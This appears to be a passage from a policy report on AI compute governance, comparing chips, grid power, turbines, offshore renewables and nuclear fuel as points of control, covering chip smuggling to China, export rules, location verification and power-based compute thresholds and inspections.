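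Customs records also suggest that servers are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Prosecutions have continued in 2026. In October, a California company owner was arrested after an FBI investigation for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries with false paperwork (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). In another case, Taiwan has reportedly indicted Nvidia employees (Dent's *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (2026)).

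Chinese companies could also rent foreign chips, which was generally legal, instead of smuggling them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sales to American companies' own data centers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports them.

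The new rule would apply at sea more easily than most of the laws in earlier sections, because it depends on who the customer is, not where the data center is. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Newer chips packed as efficiently as those at Colossus 2 could provide that much computing with about 0.6 MW of IT power. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so about four of Panthalassa's planned Ocean-4 units sharing work would exceed the threshold. The rule would apply to them if they served a Chinese company, but not if they served only American customers.

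### Checking where a chip is

Export officials normally lose track of a chip once it reaches its first buyer. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips have a way to verify their location.

The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip uses a key that only it holds to answer, and the server times the reply. A signal can travel at most 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. A cheater can only delay the answer, so the chip can't appear closer than it is.

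This would work much better on land than at sea. A satellite link might lengthen the round trip to 40 milliseconds, which would show only that the chip was within 6,000 km. For a drifting data center, the satellite company's record of the terminal's position would be far more precise.

### What China can make for itself

Chip controls would stop working if China could make enough good chips of its own, but it is still a long way from that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

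Memory is the main obstacle to Chinese AI chip production for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese companies make little of it. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Lithography is a longer-term obstacle. Without EUV machines, China's leading chip factory can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects China's advanced lithography machines to arrive after 2030, so chip controls should keep much of their effect until then, provided the US government doesn't relax them further.

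### The criteria side by side

| Input | Can outsiders detect it? | Can a government deny it to one user? | Can outsiders measure it? | How concentrated is the supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Hardly, until a site holds many thousands | Partly; smugglers got about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 | Yes, from published speeds | One EUV supplier; TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge chips |
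| Grid power | Yes; FERC suggests special rules from 50 MW | Partly; the user can leave the grid | Yes, with a meter | Usually one utility per area, but thousands worldwide |
| Gas turbines | Yes; up to 69 trailer units at Southaven | Weakly; delivery slots run to 2031, but smaller engines are available | Yes, from rated output | Three companies make about three quarters of large turbines |
| Offshore renewables | A farm of 147 wind turbines, easily; a 200 kW drifting unit, hardly | Near a coast, yes; on the high seas, hardly | Roughly; average output is 20% to 55% of the maximum | Many makers |
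| Reactors | Yes; Long Mott's permit took 19 months | Yes, by refusing a licence | Yes; the licence sets a maximum power | Few vendors, most without a finished small reactor |
| Nuclear fuel | Usually, from export licences | Yes, but a running reactor has 9 to 18 months of fuel left on average | Yes; about 24 tonnes a year for 1.1 GW | Four companies have 99% of enrichment capacity |

Reactors and their fuel meet these criteria about as well as chips do, and meet some of them better, so nuclear power is the only form of off-grid energy that would give governments a new chokepoint. But a data center's owner can avoid it by choosing gas or solar power, whereas no AI developer can train a frontier model without chips.

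### Leaving the grid doesn't mean leaving the chip makers

A data center's power source has almost no effect on where its chips come from. At the Abilene building's density, a gigawatt of IT load needs about 500,000 chips, or 8% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, so Nvidia would almost certainly notice a customer that large. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case, the largest on Epoch AI's list, would use only about 160 MW at the same density.

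Huawei could not easily supply a gigawatt site either. Its Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a gigawatt would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The Chinese government could probably direct that many chips to its own project, but a private company could not buy them without being noticed.

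A chip seller, or the government that licenses it, could refuse to equip an off-grid data center just as easily as one on the grid. Either would rarely have a legal reason to do so at present, because about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where buyers don't need an export licence. To oversee an American company's off-grid data center through chips, Congress would need to pass a domestic rule, such as one requiring sellers to report large purchases and where the buyer installs the chips.

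Another weakness is that a seller normally can't switch off a chip after delivery. A new control therefore wouldn't affect sites that already have their hardware, though this matters less each year because sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in new computing capacity at about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total kept that pace for two years, today's chips would make up only about a sixth of it.

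### Is power the real limit?

People who think energy is the better point of control argue that power now limits AI more than chips do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. The seven-year waits in northern Virginia and the turbine backlog support this view. They can also point out that a gigawatt site is very hard to hide, while a smuggler can fit a server full of chips into a crate.

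Others think power is too easy to replace. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. The war in Iran was a partial test of this. In April 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You judged that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas tankers, could slow the AI buildout but probably wouldn't derail it.

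AI is also a small part of total electricity use. The world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, while worldwide electricity consumption averaged roughly 3,500 GW. A government rationing energy to keep it from AI would have to watch a huge number of other users, who could resell it or switch to computing themselves. Rationing chips would involve far fewer other users, because almost nobody outside AI needs a hundred thousand of the latest AI chips.

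The second view is more convincing on control. A shortage slows everyone who needs power, but a point of control has to let an authority refuse one buyer and supply another. Utilities can do that only with customers who want a grid connection, and turbine makers only with customers who want a large turbine soon. Nadella's problem shows that power is scarce where Microsoft builds, and off-grid developers are responding to that scarcity.

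The answer also varies by country. China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States does, and its AI companies are mainly short of good chips, which they can partly make up for by using more chips and more electricity. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2. A Chinese developer with Huawei chips would therefore need about two and a half times as much power as an American one for the same computing power, so a limit on energy would constrain it more. But China is also the country most able to get around such a limit by building more generating capacity.

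### Limits set in megawatts

Proposed international agreements usually set their thresholds in computing terms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, describes limits on the total number of operations or on processing speed. Power can stand in for these, but only with some assumptions:

training compute = power × time × operations per joule

Take the threshold of 10^26 operations above which the revoked US executive order required developers to report a model. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With its share of the servers, cooling and losses, it accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts of a site's power, so the site gets about 2.3 × 10^11 operations from each joule. A 100-day run then needs:

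10^26 ÷ (8,640,000 seconds × 2.3 × 10^11) ≈ 50 million watts, or 50 MW

That happens to equal the threshold FERC has suggested for large grid customers. But a developer could do the same training at 25 MW over 200 days and stay under a 50 MW limit. A limit on total computing operations would cover both runs.

Efficiency gains make a fixed power limit looser every year. AI hardware does about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI, so a 50 MW site could do about twice as much computing after two years and 5.4 times as much after five. To keep the limit equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 9 MW after five years, which would also cover many ordinary data centers and factories. Nvidia claims a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt from its Rubin chips alone over the previous generation. Better algorithms weaken a power limit further, as they do any limit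 on compute.

A power limit would hold up better as a way to find the very largest training runs, which need more power every year because their compute is growing much faster than efficiency. It would work badly as a lasting limit on models with a fixed dangerous ability, because such models will need less power every year.

The European Union already uses a power threshold, though not to regulate AI. Since 2024 it has required operators to report the energy use of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, whether or not it is on the grid. At Colossus 2's computing power per kilowatt, that is about 600 H100-equivalents, close to the threshold in the new American chip rule. However, an Ocean-4 unit would produce only 200 kilowatts, so a fleet of them could escape a similar rule unless regulators counted the units together.

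Power would probably be more useful as a cross-check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows two tests from nuclear inspections, which are whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. If a company declared 100,000 H100s, its site should draw about 170 MW at its peak. If it drew 300 MW, inspectors should look for undeclared equipment. This works for large discrepancies, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing a known site could do. They also found that inspectors can tighten this limit a lot if they can rerun the declared work.

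No utility meters the electricity at an off-grid site. If the site burns gas, inspectors could check its fuel supply instead, since a pipeline company meters what it delivers and outsiders can count LNG tankers. If the owner took twice as much gas as the declared power required, inspectors would have good reason to visit. Wind and wave farms buy no fuel, so inspectors would have to install their own meters on the generators. That is practical for a hundred wind platforms but much less so for thousands of drifting units.
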